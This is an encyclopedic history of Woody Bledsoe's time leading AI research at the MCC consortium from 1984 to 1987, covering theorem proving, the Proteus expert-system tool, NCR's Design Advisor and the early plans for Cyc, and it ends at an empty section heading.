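# Woody Bledsoe as head of artificial intelligence research at MCC, 1984 to 1987

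## How a theorem-proving mathematician came to run MCC's AI group

Woodrow Wilson "Woody" Bledsoe (1921–1995) was an American mathematician who spent much of his career getting computers to prove theorems. From 1984 to 1987, on leave from the University of Texas at Austin, he was vice president for artificial intelligence (AI) at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an Austin research consortium owned and funded by about 20 American companies. Ballantyne, Boyer and Hines (1996), in *Woody Bledsoe*, count him among the founders of AI for his early work on pattern recognition and automated reasoning, which includes theorem proving. All three had worked with him, and Boyer joined him at MCC, so their account is friendly. It is also the fullest, and most of what follows about his life comes from the version kept by the University of Texas at Austin, *In Memoriam Woodrow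 Wilson Bledsoe*.

### Why rival companies set up MCC

MCC began as a response to Japan's plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would understand human language, reason and learn. UT Austin News, in *That Time a UT Professor and AI Pioneer Wound Up on the Unabomber's List*, dates the alarm to 1981, when Japan announced the plan. It centered on inference machines, computers designed to draw conclusions from stored facts at high speed. Clifford (1984), in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, put the cost at $450 million, most of it from the eight manufacturers taking part. American firms had reason to take the plan seriously, because only three of them still made the latest memory chips in any volume, and those three lost a combined $46.5 million on them in 1982.

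William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, argued that American companies lacked the capital to fund long-range research individually and should pay for it together. He persuaded a dozen competitors. Clifford suggests that MCC was designed as much to counter IBM and AT&T, neither of which joined, as to counter Japan. IBM's electronics sales were nearly $29 billion a year, against about $32 billion for the 13 companies then in MCC combined.

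Accounts date MCC's founding to either 1982 or 1983 because it was formed in stages. Lundstrom, in *An overview of MCC and its Research*, writes that MCC was chartered in August 1982, chose Austin as its headquarters in May 1983, and had research under way by the end of that year. *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, the IC2 Institute's history of the consortium, uses the 1982 date and calls MCC the first for-profit research consortium in the United States. The University of Texas at Austin memorial states that 20 companies formed MCC in 1983, but that number is too high for that date. Bivens (1985), in *Computer consortium on course*, counted 12 charter members, and 20 shareholders only by February 1985.

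The companies hired Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency and served as deputy director of the CIA, to run MCC. In Texas State University's *Interview with Admiral Bobby Ray Inman* (1986), he said that he got the first call on October 4, 1982, and became the first employee when they reached an agreement on January 21, 1983. Fifty-seven places in 27 states then bid for the headquarters. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, Texas offered twenty acres, a $22 million building at a rent of $1 a year, subsidized mortgages for the staff and corporate jets for recruiting. San Antonio had made the first persuasive pitch, but MCC chose Austin, where Bledsoe taught, because it had the University of Texas's main campus.

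MCC's money came from its member companies. Doug Lenat, a computer scientist whom Bledsoe recruited in 1984, recalled that about 20 companies each paid $2 million to $3 million a year, or $40 million to $50 million in all. He was speaking at a reunion of AI entrepreneurs, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), and he stressed that none of the money came from the government in those years. At the time, Bivens reported an internal budget of $30 million for 1984 and a planned $65 million for 1986, so Lenat's total fits the middle of Bledsoe's term but is too high for its start. After paying an entry fee, each company chose which research programs to fund and committed its money for three to ten years. In return, it got exclusive licenses to the results for three years. According to Lundstrom, writing some years later, each program also had an advisory board drawn from the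 companies funding it, so a research director could expect their close attention.

Competitors who do research together face a legal risk because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from colluding. The Justice Department had given MCC informal approval, but private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), which became law on October 11, 1984, reduced that risk. It required courts to judge whether joint research was reasonable, taking its effects on competition into account, rather than treat it as illegal in itself. If a venture notified the government of its members and aims, a successful plaintiff could recover only actual damages, with interest and costs. Existing ventures had 90 days to file, and MCC did so on December 21, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (1996).

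By then Bledsoe had been in his post for more than half a year, so the company's legal footing was still uncertain when he joined. Lenat remembered the act as a ten-year promise that depended on IBM staying out. The act's text contains no time limit and names no company, which is a reason to treat Lenat's other recollections as approximate too.

### A scientist who kept ending up in charge

Bledsoe had managed research for paying clients before MCC, and had quit. After earning a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1953, he joined the Sandia Corporation, a defense laboratory in Albuquerque. There he worked on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a large system, such as a telephone network or a battlefield, affect one another. (UT Austin News reports that he taught at Berkeley until 1960. The memorial's dates are more credible because they fit with a letter-recognition method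 he published with a Sandia colleague in 1959.) In 1960 he and two others left to start Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, California, which was funded mainly by AI contracts from the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

Bledsoe learned early, from a commercial job there, that a research result may not meet a customer's needs. The magazine *McCall's* wanted a program to read its subscribers' addresses, printed from metal plates, into a computer. Bledsoe's program met the agreed error rate on the sample data but failed on the real data, because the magazine had reused plates from canceled subscriptions and traces of the old addresses showed through.

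As Panoramic's president, Bledsoe spent more and more of his time on administration and travel and, he later wrote, "less time with the thing I loved, namely science." He left to join the mathematics department at the University of Texas in January 1966. He became chair in 1967, when the department had split into two camps over the methods of R. L. Moore, who taught entirely by question and answer and forbade his students to use books. Bledsoe sympathized with Moore's side, having decided on mathematics in a course taught that way, but his successor credited him with holding the whole department together. He served a second two-year term from 1973, and by 1975 the mathematics faculty had doubled.

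Bledsoe also chaired the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1977 and sat on its board of trustees from 1978 to 1983. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence named him president-elect in 1983, and he helped organize its 1984 annual meeting in Austin. The contacts he made in these roles were probably as useful as his mathematical work to MCC, a new company that needed to hire AI researchers quickly.

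### Proving theorems by machine

Automated theorem proving means getting a computer to find or check proofs. A person supplies a statement and a set of axioms, which the program takes as given. The program looks for a chain of permitted steps from the axioms to the statement. Each step is easy to check, but the chain is hard to find because many steps are permitted at every point and few of them lead toward the statement.

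When Bledsoe took up the subject in 1966, nearly everyone in it used resolution, a method that Robinson had published the year before. The program adds the denial of the statement to the axioms and tries to derive a contradiction. It first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or." Then it applies one rule over and over: find two clauses of which one asserts something that the other denies, strike out that pair, and join whatever is left into a new clause. Take these two lines:

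1. x is not divisible by 4, or x is even.
2. 12 is divisible by 4.

When x is 12, the first half of line 1 is the negation of line 2. The program strikes both out, which leaves the new clause "12 is even." If that was the statement to prove, the program had begun by adding its negation, "12 is not even." These two clauses cancel and leave the empty clause, which is the contradiction the program was searching for.

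Logicians call resolution complete because it will eventually reach the empty clause if the statement follows from the axioms. But this can take too long, because the program can combine each new clause with all the others. Suppose a problem starts with 10 clauses and every pair yields one new clause. After one round there are 55 clauses, after two rounds 1,495, and after three more than 1.1 million. In practice most pairs do not match, so the growth is slower, but an unrestricted program still soon produces more clauses than its computer can handle. Axioms about inequalities, which became one of Bledsoe's specialties, cause some of the worst growth.

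Researchers responded by forbidding some of the combinations. The "set of support" strategy, introduced in 1965, kept the program focused on the statement to be proved by stopping it from combining clauses that came from the axioms alone. Such a restriction could block the only route to a proof, and in 1970 Bledsoe and his student Robert Anderson published a general way to show that a given restriction would not do so. But restricted programs often needed more rounds to find a proof, which offset much of what they saved by making fewer combinations in each round.

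Bledsoe had different doubts about resolution. In the summer of 1966, back at Sandia, he and E. J. Gilbert began writing a program to check proofs in set theory. They noticed that proofs using only the minimal rules of logic are long and tedious, so people take larger steps as they move further from elementary logic, until the steps settle at a comfortable length. Resolution kept the computer to the smallest steps. Bledsoe changed his approach after his resolution program could hardly prove a rather simple theorem in set theory. He added a few rules for rewriting expressions and splitting a goal into parts, and found that this theorem and others like it became very easy to prove. He published the method in 1971. In a 1977 survey, he attributed the resolution program's difficulty to the computer "not doing what a human would do."

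To show that two sets are equal, a student typically shows that each lies inside the other, which turns one goal into two smaller ones. To show that the overlap of A and B lies inside A, the student takes any member of the overlap and replaces "belongs to the overlap" with "belongs to A and belongs to B," which completes the proof. Programs that work this way are called natural deduction provers. Each replacement does in one step what may take resolution several, and the program never has to break the problem into clauses that no mathematician would recognize.

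The switch meant giving up any general guarantee that the program would find every proof, because the new rules were chosen to suit particular subjects such as set theory or calculus. Resolution provers later gained better search strategies and faster implementations, and by the early 1990s they had settled open questions in mathematics. Bledsoe himself never stopped working on resolution. But he was right about the programs he had at the time, which stalled on problems that students find easy.

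He pursued the new approach mainly through the UT Prover, which he and his students used in various versions for most of a decade. It split a theorem into subgoals, worked on them in turn and backed up when a path looked wrong. In *A Man-Machine Theorem-Proving System*, Bledsoe and Bruell describe a version that displayed the current goal on a screen in ordinary mathematical form, so that a user could follow the proof and step in only when necessary. The user could suggest an intermediate result, say which definition to expand, supply an object that the theorem claimed to exist, or tell the program to give up on a goal. Bledsoe had divided work between people and the computer in a similar way at Panoramic, where operators marked the eyes and other features on photographs of faces before the computer compared them.

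Bledsoe and Bruell used the system to prove a few theorems in general topology. Other versions proved the standard theorems about limits in calculus and found small counterexamples to conjectures in topology. The version most obviously useful to a computer company had extra rules for inequalities between whole numbers and was the proof engine of a very large project in program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires.

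### The appointment

According to the University of Texas at Austin memorial, Bledsoe offered MCC his help, and Inman responded by proposing that he become vice president in charge of the AI group. The memorial dates his acceptance to the spring of 1984, while Lenat and UT Austin News put it early in the year. He took leave from the university, and an AAAI officers' list gives his affiliation as "University of Texas at Austin and MCC."

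Inman's reasons for choosing a professor can only be inferred, but six of MCC's seven project directors in early 1985 came from outside the member companies. Bledsoe's work on theorem proving was also relevant to the consortium's business, since the Japanese machines were meant to do deduction, and he had spent 18 years learning how deduction by computer goes wrong. His own reasons are harder to guess, because he had left Panoramic to escape just this kind of job and was 62 when he took it on again.

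A University of Texas Libraries catalogue description, reproduced in SNAC's *Bledsoe, W. W*, credits Bledsoe with having "helped found" MCC. The dates do not support this, because when he accepted, MCC had been chartered for well over a year and Inman had been running it for about as long. The memorial does not date Bledsoe's offer, so he may have given some informal help earlier. The phrase is fair if it refers to the AI group, which he built. The company was also still getting established when he arrived. Inman thought it had started too slowly and was not sure it would succeed until the summer of 1984.

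In the plans Clifford described at the start of 1984, AI was part of Alpha-Omega, a ten-year effort to develop advanced computing in general and the largest of MCC's four programs. The Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs*, a summary from late 1986, lists AI alongside separate programs for databases, human interfaces and parallel processing. Bledsoe's group was to find new ways of representing human knowledge in a computer and build tools that would apply human expertise to practical work.

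## Recruiting staff and choosing projects

Bledsoe had to build the AI group while the companies that owned MCC were seeking the same researchers. *Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence* (Kernoff, 1986), a directory for job hunters, investors and others, listed 38 companies actively recruiting AI staff. Thirteen of them, including Boeing, Kodak and Motorola, were among MCC's 21 owners. The owners also contributed scientists and engineers to the programs they backed, but a company struggling to hire AI specialists had good reason to keep its best ones for itself.

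Inman also worried about whether talented people would move to central Texas. Electronics (1985), a trade weekly whose Dallas bureau chief interviewed him regularly, reported that he was still worried in 1983 but no longer was by early 1984, about when Bledsoe joined. Good hires also brought in money, because companies that had joined one MCC program signed up for others after seeing the staff.

Bledsoe also had to decide what the group would work on. MCC planned ten years of advanced computing research, but member companies had to commit for only three. If the group did only long-range research, the companies would have to decide whether to renew before they had seen many results. Tools for building expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field, could be ready much sooner. But several companies already sold such tools, and MCC existed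 to do research that its members could not afford separately.

The group built Proteus, a tool for making expert systems, which reached the member companies in 1985. Its long-range project was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge for computers, and Bledsoe needed Doug Lenat for it.

### How Lenat came to Austin

Bledsoe spent a semester of the 1977–78 academic year at Carnegie Mellon University, where Lenat was an assistant professor. The two men worked together there and kept in touch after Lenat moved to Stanford. In the early 1980s Lenat published four articles on heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search when there are too many possibilities to try them all. In a 1996 recollection quoted in the University of Texas at Austin memorial, he said this work gradually convinced him that machine learning, theorem proving, and the understanding of language and speech were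 all "hitting a brick wall" because the programs had no large store of common sense to draw on.

A program cannot determine what "it" refers to in "the jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall" without the information that tall things do not fit into short spaces. People know a vast number of such facts and rarely state them.

At the reunion that the Computer History Museum recorded in 2018, Lenat recalled a related warning that expert systems would not scale up, partly because a large set of rules is hard to keep consistent. If builders must compare each new rule with every existing one, a system of 100 rules takes about 5,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 rules takes about 50 million. The builders of each system also started from nothing. Lenat thought that a shared store of the rules everyone knows, perhaps tens of millions of them, might make each new expert system ten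 to a hundred times cheaper to build. Cyc therefore had a commercial as well as a scientific purpose, although the companies would have to wait years for the savings.

Lenat's 1996 list of stalled fields may partly reflect the occasion, since he was remembering a man who had spent decades on theorem proving. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had made the same diagnosis, but their examples were machine learning, automatic programming and natural language understanding. It is therefore uncertain whether Lenat told Bledsoe in 1984 that theorem proving was stuck. Bledsoe might well have agreed, since he already thought that theorem-proving research should include the way mathematicians draw on background knowledge, including common sense.

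According to Lenat's 1996 account, Bledsoe realized on joining MCC that building a giant store of common sense was just the kind of project the consortium existed to pursue, and he telephoned Lenat. Lenat came to talk about the idea, met Inman, and found the combination of Bledsoe and Inman "irresistible." MCC's willingness to pay for long, risky research also attracted him. He moved to Austin as MCC's principal scientist. Moving was easy in Texas, and he remembered being in a house about 48 hours after finding it, apparently with some help from the banks.

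In 2018 he gave a different account, which did not mention Bledsoe. He said Inman "came to see me at Stanford," looking for principal scientists to coordinate the research.

Both accounts can be true if Bledsoe telephoned Lenat and Inman made a separate trip to California, before or after Lenat's visit. Lenat recalled that the governor of Texas gave up his private jet to fly MCC's recruiters and senior people around the country, so the trip would have been easy. It is unclear who approached Lenat first and where he first met Inman. Lenat also had a reason to tell each version to its audience. In 1996 he was honoring Bledsoe, a friend who had died the year before, and in 2018 he was explaining MCC to software entrepreneurs and historians, to whom Inman was more relevant.

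The 1996 account of the first contact is more credible. Lenat gave it 22 years closer to the events, and it explains why MCC would have thought of him, since its new head of AI had already worked with him. The later account omits the telephone call but does not rule it out.

Lenat, who led MCC's Cyc project, wrote that he and Mary Shepherd began it in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success," but saw no alternative to trying (Lenat 1995). He wrote this eleven years later, and there is no way to tell whether he was as frank with Bledsoe and Inman at the time.

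### Staff from the university

Robert Boyer, a fellow professor at the University of Texas who had earned his doctorate under Bledsoe in 1971, took leave to join him at MCC. Boyer was by then an established figure in theorem proving, and the prover he had built with J Moore was the subject of a 1979 book. Bledsoe had published with Michael Ballantyne since 1977 and with Larry Hines, one of his doctoral students, since 1980. Ballantyne and Hines later wrote a memorial of Bledsoe with Boyer, but its passage on MCC names only Boyer, so it does not establish what posts, if any, the other two held there. Hines finished his doctorate in 1988, the year after Bledsoe returned to the university.

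Jonathan Slocum also came from the university, where he had run a machine-translation project at the Linguistics Research Center. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he worked at MCC from 1984 to 1988 and directed NABU, a project on processing several human languages, while teaching computer science part-time at the university until 1985. He lists his post under both the AI and "HI" (presumably human interface) laboratories, so Bledsoe may not have been responsible for NABU throughout that time. It is also unclear whether Bledsoe hired him.

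No staff list or budget for the AI group has been found. MCC employed close to 400 people at the end of 1985. An even split among its seven programs would have put about 55 in each, but some of those employees were administrators, and the programs probably differed in size. Lenat recalled that dozens of people worked on Cyc, but over more than ten years.

The funding is equally hard to determine. The AI group shared its backers with the three other parts of the advanced computing research, and Electronics reported that the number of backers had risen from six to eight. Cycorp, the company that Lenat later formed to sell Cyc, puts research spending on the project at $100 million over about a decade. That averages about $10 million a year, which would have been a third of MCC's internal budget in 1984. Cyc almost certainly cost much less than that in Bledsoe's first year, and probably in the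 next two.

Hiring people he knew let Bledsoe judge candidates from years of shared work. Many companies were competing for the same few specialists, and a call from a friend may have done more than a recruiter's letter to persuade someone to leave Stanford. Because the university was nearby, Boyer could keep his professorship while trying MCC, as Bledsoe had done. This also made it easy for both of them to leave.

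By hiring friends, Bledsoe risked building a group that shared his own interests. Boyer, Ballantyne and Hines all worked on theorem proving, which was not why the member companies had joined MCC. A director may also find it harder to turn down a friend's proposal or end a friend's project. But Lenat, the most important of the hires, wanted to do research quite unlike Bledsoe's, so hiring him made the group broader.

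It is hard to judge how much Bledsoe relied on such ties, because most of the names come from a memoir by his friends. They were less likely to mention researchers who had answered an advertisement or whom a member company had lent to MCC. There is also no record of whom he tried and failed to hire.

### What Bledsoe thought AI researchers should work on

In August 1985, more than a year into the job, Bledsoe gave the presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles. He began with his daydream of a computer with eyes, ears, arms and legs as well as a brain, which had drawn him into the field 25 years earlier. In the published version, *I Had a Dream* (1986), he added that he had been excited by the thought of "seeing a machine act like a human being." He had not dreamed of making money for his employer or helping his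 country, though he had no objection to either. This was candid for an MCC vice president, since the member companies were paying him to help them make money and keep up with Japan.

Bledsoe named large knowledge bases (stores of facts and rules that a program can reason with), machine learning, and reasoning by analogy and common sense among the areas that needed research. He expected progress to be slow and defended working in steps. He complained that critics allowed physicists to approach fusion power gradually but blamed AI researchers for not "jumping to infinity" in one step. He thought a program that could converse in restricted English was a proper step toward one that could pass for human in conversation.

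Bledsoe advised young researchers to try a promising idea quickly and "waste a little money to get some early feedback," because studying the problem forever would cost even more and be less exciting. He thought the harder part was analyzing what had happened in the experiment, revising the theory and carrying on. Anyone unwilling to do that "should not be entrusted with research funds." He also said he had never met a contented researcher who was worth his salary. If he applied these standards at MCC, he was looking for impatient people who could face a bad result.

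Cyc matched much of this list. It was a large knowledge base of common sense, and Lenat planned for it to reason by analogy. He left machine learning for later. He planned for people to enter knowledge by hand for about ten years, until the system knew enough, in the mid-1990s, to start collecting more through learning and reading. The main accounts of the AI group mention no separate machine-learning project during Bledsoe's term.

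The advice about cheap, early experiments suits Proteus better than Cyc. Lenat did start quickly, and his team could try out small parts of the knowledge base as they built it. But his central claim was that enough common sense would revive several stalled fields, and nobody could test that properly until the knowledge base was very large. Building it would take far more than "a little money." Bledsoe's rule was a good reason to start Cyc, but it was little help in deciding how long to fund it.

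The address is also weak evidence of how he chose projects. He gave it well after Lenat had started work, so he may have been describing the program he already had. He was speaking to a whole field as president of a society, rather than setting out a plan for one laboratory. No known document shows which proposals he rejected, who suggested Proteus, or how he divided people and money between Proteus and Cyc.

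Four months later Bledsoe told Electronics that his program was the most "researchy" and long-term of MCC's seven. He said that intelligence itself was not well understood, and that he "would rather lay low" and have a chance to work hard. The member companies were less patient. MCC had planned to give them only technical reports in 1985, but review sessions early that year drew so much interest that it began giving them experimental software as well. Eugene Lowenthal, who ran the database program, resisted the change and expected to deliver no prototypes for two or three years. Bledsoe's group delivered an experimental version of Proteus in the spring of 1985, becoming the first at MCC to hand over any technology.

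## What the AI group delivered to the member companies

Companies that paid for an MCC program expected something they could use, and MCC delivered it through formal or informal transfers. In a formal transfer, MCC documented the technology and supported it for a set period. In an informal transfer, the companies got the technology without that support.

The member companies showed their opinion of the results mainly through their budgets. Palle Smidt, MCC's senior vice president for programs, told Electronics in December 1985 that companies were spending about 40 percent more than the targeted amounts. Smidt had an interest in sounding pleased, but MCC had also been able to raise its entry fee from $150,000 to $1 million. Companies also used one program to judge another. Before joining the chip-packaging program, Advanced Micro Devices considered how well the chip-design program it already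 funded was doing. Early results from one program could therefore help MCC sell others that had not yet produced any.

The table sets what Electronics reported that month beside a Los Angeles Times summary from November 1986.

| MCC program | December 1985 | November 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Experimental version of Proteus, handed over informally in the spring | Proteus |
| Chip design | 30,000 lines of Lisp software in November; an 80,000-line program for producing chip layouts due in December | A compiler and a design language called Music |
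| Chip packaging | Informal transfers of thin-film methods | Blueprints for new bonding techniques; several patent filings |
| Human interface | Experimental software for graphics and for analyzing syntax | Editors and graphics software; a language system, Lingo, in development |
| Software development | Technical reports and some informal transfers | No technology yet; first delivery due within months |
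| Databases | No prototypes expected for two or three years | Prototype machine in development |
| Parallel processing | No specific transfer reported | Reports for members to review, but no technology yet |

The AI group started first, but the only delivery the newspaper listed for it in November 1986 was more than a year old. This suggests that the group had delivered nothing since, though the newspaper gave each program only a line or two and may have left out later versions of Proteus.

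The two publications also disagree about when the companies got it. Electronics put the delivery in the spring of 1985, and the Los Angeles Times put it in August. MCC may have sent out a second version in August, or one of the dates may be wrong. MCC probably didn't follow an informal transfer in the spring with a formal one in August, because in December Electronics still expected no formal transfers from the AI group for several years. Electronics was writing closer to the event, so its date is more credible.

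In 1987 the label in the group's technical report numbers changed from "AI" to "ACA-AI." ACA probably stands for "advanced computer architecture," a heading that already included AI in 1985, so the new label may only reflect an existing arrangement. Apart from the new label, there is no known evidence that MCC reorganized the group that year.

### How Proteus drew conclusions and took them back

Proteus, MCC's tool for building expert systems, supplied the machinery for storing facts and applying rules, and users added the facts and rules of their own trade. Russinoff (1989) describes it as a hybrid because it combined several ways of storing knowledge and reasoning with it. Proteus may have gained features between its first delivery and that account, but its central feature, a system for withdrawing conclusions that no longer held, was there from the start. MCC intended the 1985 version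 to give companies experience with that technique.

Proteus stored knowledge mainly in frames. A frame is a record about one thing, or one kind of thing, with labeled spaces called slots for its properties. Frames work well for facts such as the color of a car, but they are awkward for a fact that relates several things, such as "truck 7 carries order 12 from Austin to Dallas." Proteus therefore also accepted predicates, which are statements that can relate any number of things.

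It had two kinds of rules. A forward rule runs as soon as its conditions hold and adds its conclusion to the stored facts. A backward rule runs only when the system needs an answer, and it breaks the question into smaller ones, much as Bledsoe's provers split a goal. Forward rules leave less work to do when a question arrives, but they may produce many conclusions that nobody needs. The person writing an "if A, then B" rule could choose either form.

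Take a warehouse that ships frozen vaccines and uses these two rules:

1. Forward: if a freezer's alarm is silent, its contents are frozen, unless the alarm is broken.
2. Backward: an order is ready to ship if it is frozen and has a truck.

A clerk enters that the alarm on freezer 3, which holds order 12, is silent. The forward rule immediately concludes that order 12 is frozen, because the alarm is silent and no one has reported it broken. The system records both reasons with the conclusion. When the clerk then asks whether order 12 is ready to ship, the backward rule checks whether the order is frozen and whether a truck is on file. The system has already concluded that the order is frozen, and it finds a truck, so it answers yes and records the reasons for that answer too.

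An hour later, a technician reports that the alarm is broken. The system withdraws "frozen," which relied partly on the alarm, and "ready to ship," which relied on "frozen." The truck remains assigned because its assignment didn't depend on the alarm. Because the system records what each conclusion depends on, it can leave the rest unchanged, which saves a great deal of work when there are thousands of conclusions. If the technician had checked the wrong freezer, deleting the report would restore both conclusions.

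Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can remove an old conclusion. An expert system needs to withdraw conclusions because much of what its users tell it is only usually true. The mathematical provers Bledsoe had spent his career on did not need to, since a theorem that follows from some axioms still follows when someone adds another.

Contradictions are harder to handle. Suppose nobody reports the alarm, but a worker opens the freezer and finds order 12 thawed. The system now records the order as both frozen and thawed. It can trace "frozen" back to the assumption that the alarm works and drop that assumption. But if a conclusion rests on several assumptions, the system needs some knowledge of the subject to pick the right one to drop.

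The system can use the same records to explain its answers. If the clerk asks why order 12 was ready to ship, it can list the facts and rules that led to that answer. These explanations matter to a company because its engineers are unlikely to act on advice they cannot check.

### NCR's chip-design adviser

NCR, a maker of computers and cash registers, is the only member company known to have built something with Proteus. *An Expert System Application in Semicustom VLSI Design* (Steele, 1987) describes a prototype from NCR's microelectronics division in Colorado. An engineer gave the program a netlist, a list of a chip's components and the connections between them. The program advised on the design's performance, ease of manufacture and testing, and overall quality. It ran on a Symbolics machine, a computer designed for Lisp.

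NCR began selling a program called Design Advisor in 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times, it was the first product from MCC's research. Tech Monitor reported that NCR offered it as a remote service at $4,000 per design and planned a version for engineers' own workstations for the following year. Design Advisor took the same input as Steele's prototype and gave the same four kinds of advice, so it was almost certainly a commercial version of that prototype.

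If so, MCC's first commercial success came from the AI group's tool, but in another program's field. The magazine *Electronics* had predicted that the chip-design group's layout software would be the first prototype companies used as a basis for products.

An NCR vice president called Design Advisor the first example of MCC technology that was "appropriate and needed by its participants." He was promoting a new product, and computer analysts were more cautious, noting that many other companies had already developed similar programs. Expert-system tools such as ART and KEE were also available by then, so NCR could probably have built Design Advisor without MCC. Proteus showed that a member company could turn the consortium's research into a product it could sell, but it is weaker evidence that the companies needed a consortium to develop one.

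### What Lenat planned for Cyc

Cyc was meant to fix weaknesses that an expert system built with Proteus would have shared. Lenat and colleagues wrote that programs were brittle, failing on problems their builders had not foreseen, and that they took too much labor to build because people had to enter all the knowledge by hand. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), a later paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, gives the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases, which might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles.

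Someone writing a rule in a tool like Proteus can add "unless the alarm is broken," but only if they think of it. Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to find such exceptions itself. Their example was a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails when the patient lies. Builders of an ordinary expert system would have to list the subjects people lie about and update the list as society changed.

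Cyc would instead prompt the user to classify the doctor's question as a type of action. The user would choose "querying," which Cyc already represented as a form of communication. Its frames for communicating and remembering listed what each requires: the listener has to understand, the speaker has to want to convey the message, and the memory has to be accurate. Cyc would negate these conditions to find ways the rule could fail, even if the rule's author had not thought of them. The patient may have misunderstood the question, been unwilling to tell the truth or remembered wrongly.

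This could work only if Cyc already knew a great deal about communication, memory and other subjects. Lenat's team set out to gather that knowledge from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They were less interested in what the articles stated than in what the writers assumed readers already knew.

The first article they tried was about coke, the fuel made by heating coal without air. They made a frame for it, with slots for its color, ingredients, uses and so on. Then they moved each fact to the most general frame it applied to, so they would not have to enter it again for every similar thing. Next they wrote down what the article had left out, such as the fact that nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke were worth more than the coal. This is true of industrial processes in general, so it too could go into a more general frame.

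They also looked for facts that a reader must supply between one sentence and the next. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had given them an example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To get a program to infer the same, the team had to record that people react only to events they know about, that news of famous people spreads, and that old enemies take an interest in each other.

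Even short statements could be ambiguous. The team found six possible meanings in the claim that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be short in absolute terms, for example, or smaller in proportion to the body than those of other water birds. The team made a separate kind of slot for each meaning.

### Copying, editing and analogy

Lenat and colleagues relied on "copy and edit" to reduce the labor. Someone adding a new concept would find a similar one, copy its frame and change what differed. A frame for patients could start as a copy of the one for students, because both are people who receive a service. A close match became more likely as the knowledge base grew.

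People already built expert systems this way. The new idea was for Cyc to help by finding analogies, first suggesting what to copy and then doing some of the editing. In the paper's main example, Cyc's knowledge base contains an analogy between medical treatment and warfare, with bacteria corresponding to enemy soldiers, infection to invasion and drugs to weapons. It also has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart. Cyc would point out the gap, offer to create a medical rule and make most of the substitutions itself. The analogy could also work in the other direction, so a slot recording which drugs work against a bacterium would suggest adding a slot for the weapons that work against an enemy.

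The example makes the process look easier than it is. Replacing "enemy soldiers" with "bacteria" produces a sentence about infiltrating bacteria, but someone who knows medicine still has to decide whether it is useful advice. The paper includes a joke about how easy it is to find analogies: juries have twelve members and doughnuts come in twelves, a resemblance that might interest only someone "sequestered for a long time." A program that matches slots will find many such pairs and needs other knowledge to reject them. Lenat and colleagues admitted that their ideas about analogy might not work on a large scale.

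### The timetable and what existed by 1987

Lenat's team planned to encode about 400 articles themselves, chosen to be as different as possible. They expected this to produce about 10,000 frames, half of them for general, commonsense concepts. Then, from 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years. The team expected products later in the 1990s.

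The plan depended on how quickly the need for new commonsense frames fell as the team added articles. In the fall of 1985, each article required dozens of them. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need 3,000 commonsense frames, compared with 720,000 at 24 frames per article. The team could measure the rate long before finishing the encyclopedia, so MCC had an early check on a project that would otherwise take a decade to judge.

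Lenat and colleagues also planned to hire the large staff only after reaching the first goals. If they could not cover all 400 types of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project." This suited the companies' three-year commitments. Some of the other goals were too loose to be much use as tests. For example, if Cyc failed to improve the expert systems connected to it, one explanation they allowed was that it was not yet big enough.

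By 1987, the year Bledsoe left, the team was still going through the encyclopedia sentence by sentence. It was also putting a lot of effort into representing time, space and belief, which it had not planned to do but kept finding necessary. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not report how many frames had been entered or how often new ones were needed, so it is impossible to tell whether the 1985 forecast was holding up. They said that AI would have to avoid tasks needing a lot of common sense until Cyc or something like it succeeded. The member companies evidently had nothing from Cyc that they could use.

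Proteus reached the companies within about 18 months of Bledsoe's arrival and led to a product in about three years. Cyc had no obvious rival in the United States and fit MCC's purpose better than Proteus, but after three years the companies could not yet verify its value.

### Objections to Cyc and its later history

Many people's first objection was that everyday knowledge is endless. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that a useful system needed fewer than a million frames, which would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They supported the frame count with three estimates, each of roughly a million. The first was based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, the second on a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary, and the third on a guess by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood.

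The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because an encyclopedia article, a dictionary word and a memory are different things and may not each correspond to a fixed number of frames. The cost estimate was certainly too low, since Cycorp's own figure for about a decade of research was twice as high.

Other researchers objected that Lenat was entering facts without a mathematical theory of how common sense works. He and Feigenbaum answered that formal theory had never driven a young science forward. They thought it better to build something large and learn from its failures what was missing. They complained that AI programs had stopped surprising their builders once a "fascination with axiomatizing and proving set in." This was awkward to write while working for Bledsoe, whom they thank in the paper for his influence. Their argument for experiment was reasonable, but it required the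 builders to report failures clearly, and the 1987 paper contains almost no results from Cyc.

Cyc outlasted Bledsoe's time at MCC by many years. In 1994–95 it left the consortium, and Lenat continued the work at Cycorp.

Judged from 2026, Lenat was right that programs need very broad knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter a large amount of it by hand before a program could learn much by reading. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, acquired a wide range of everyday knowledge without this manual entry. Lenat's team could not have used that method in 1985, because programs then could get practically nothing from raw text.

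## Automated reasoning at MCC and in Bledsoe's later work

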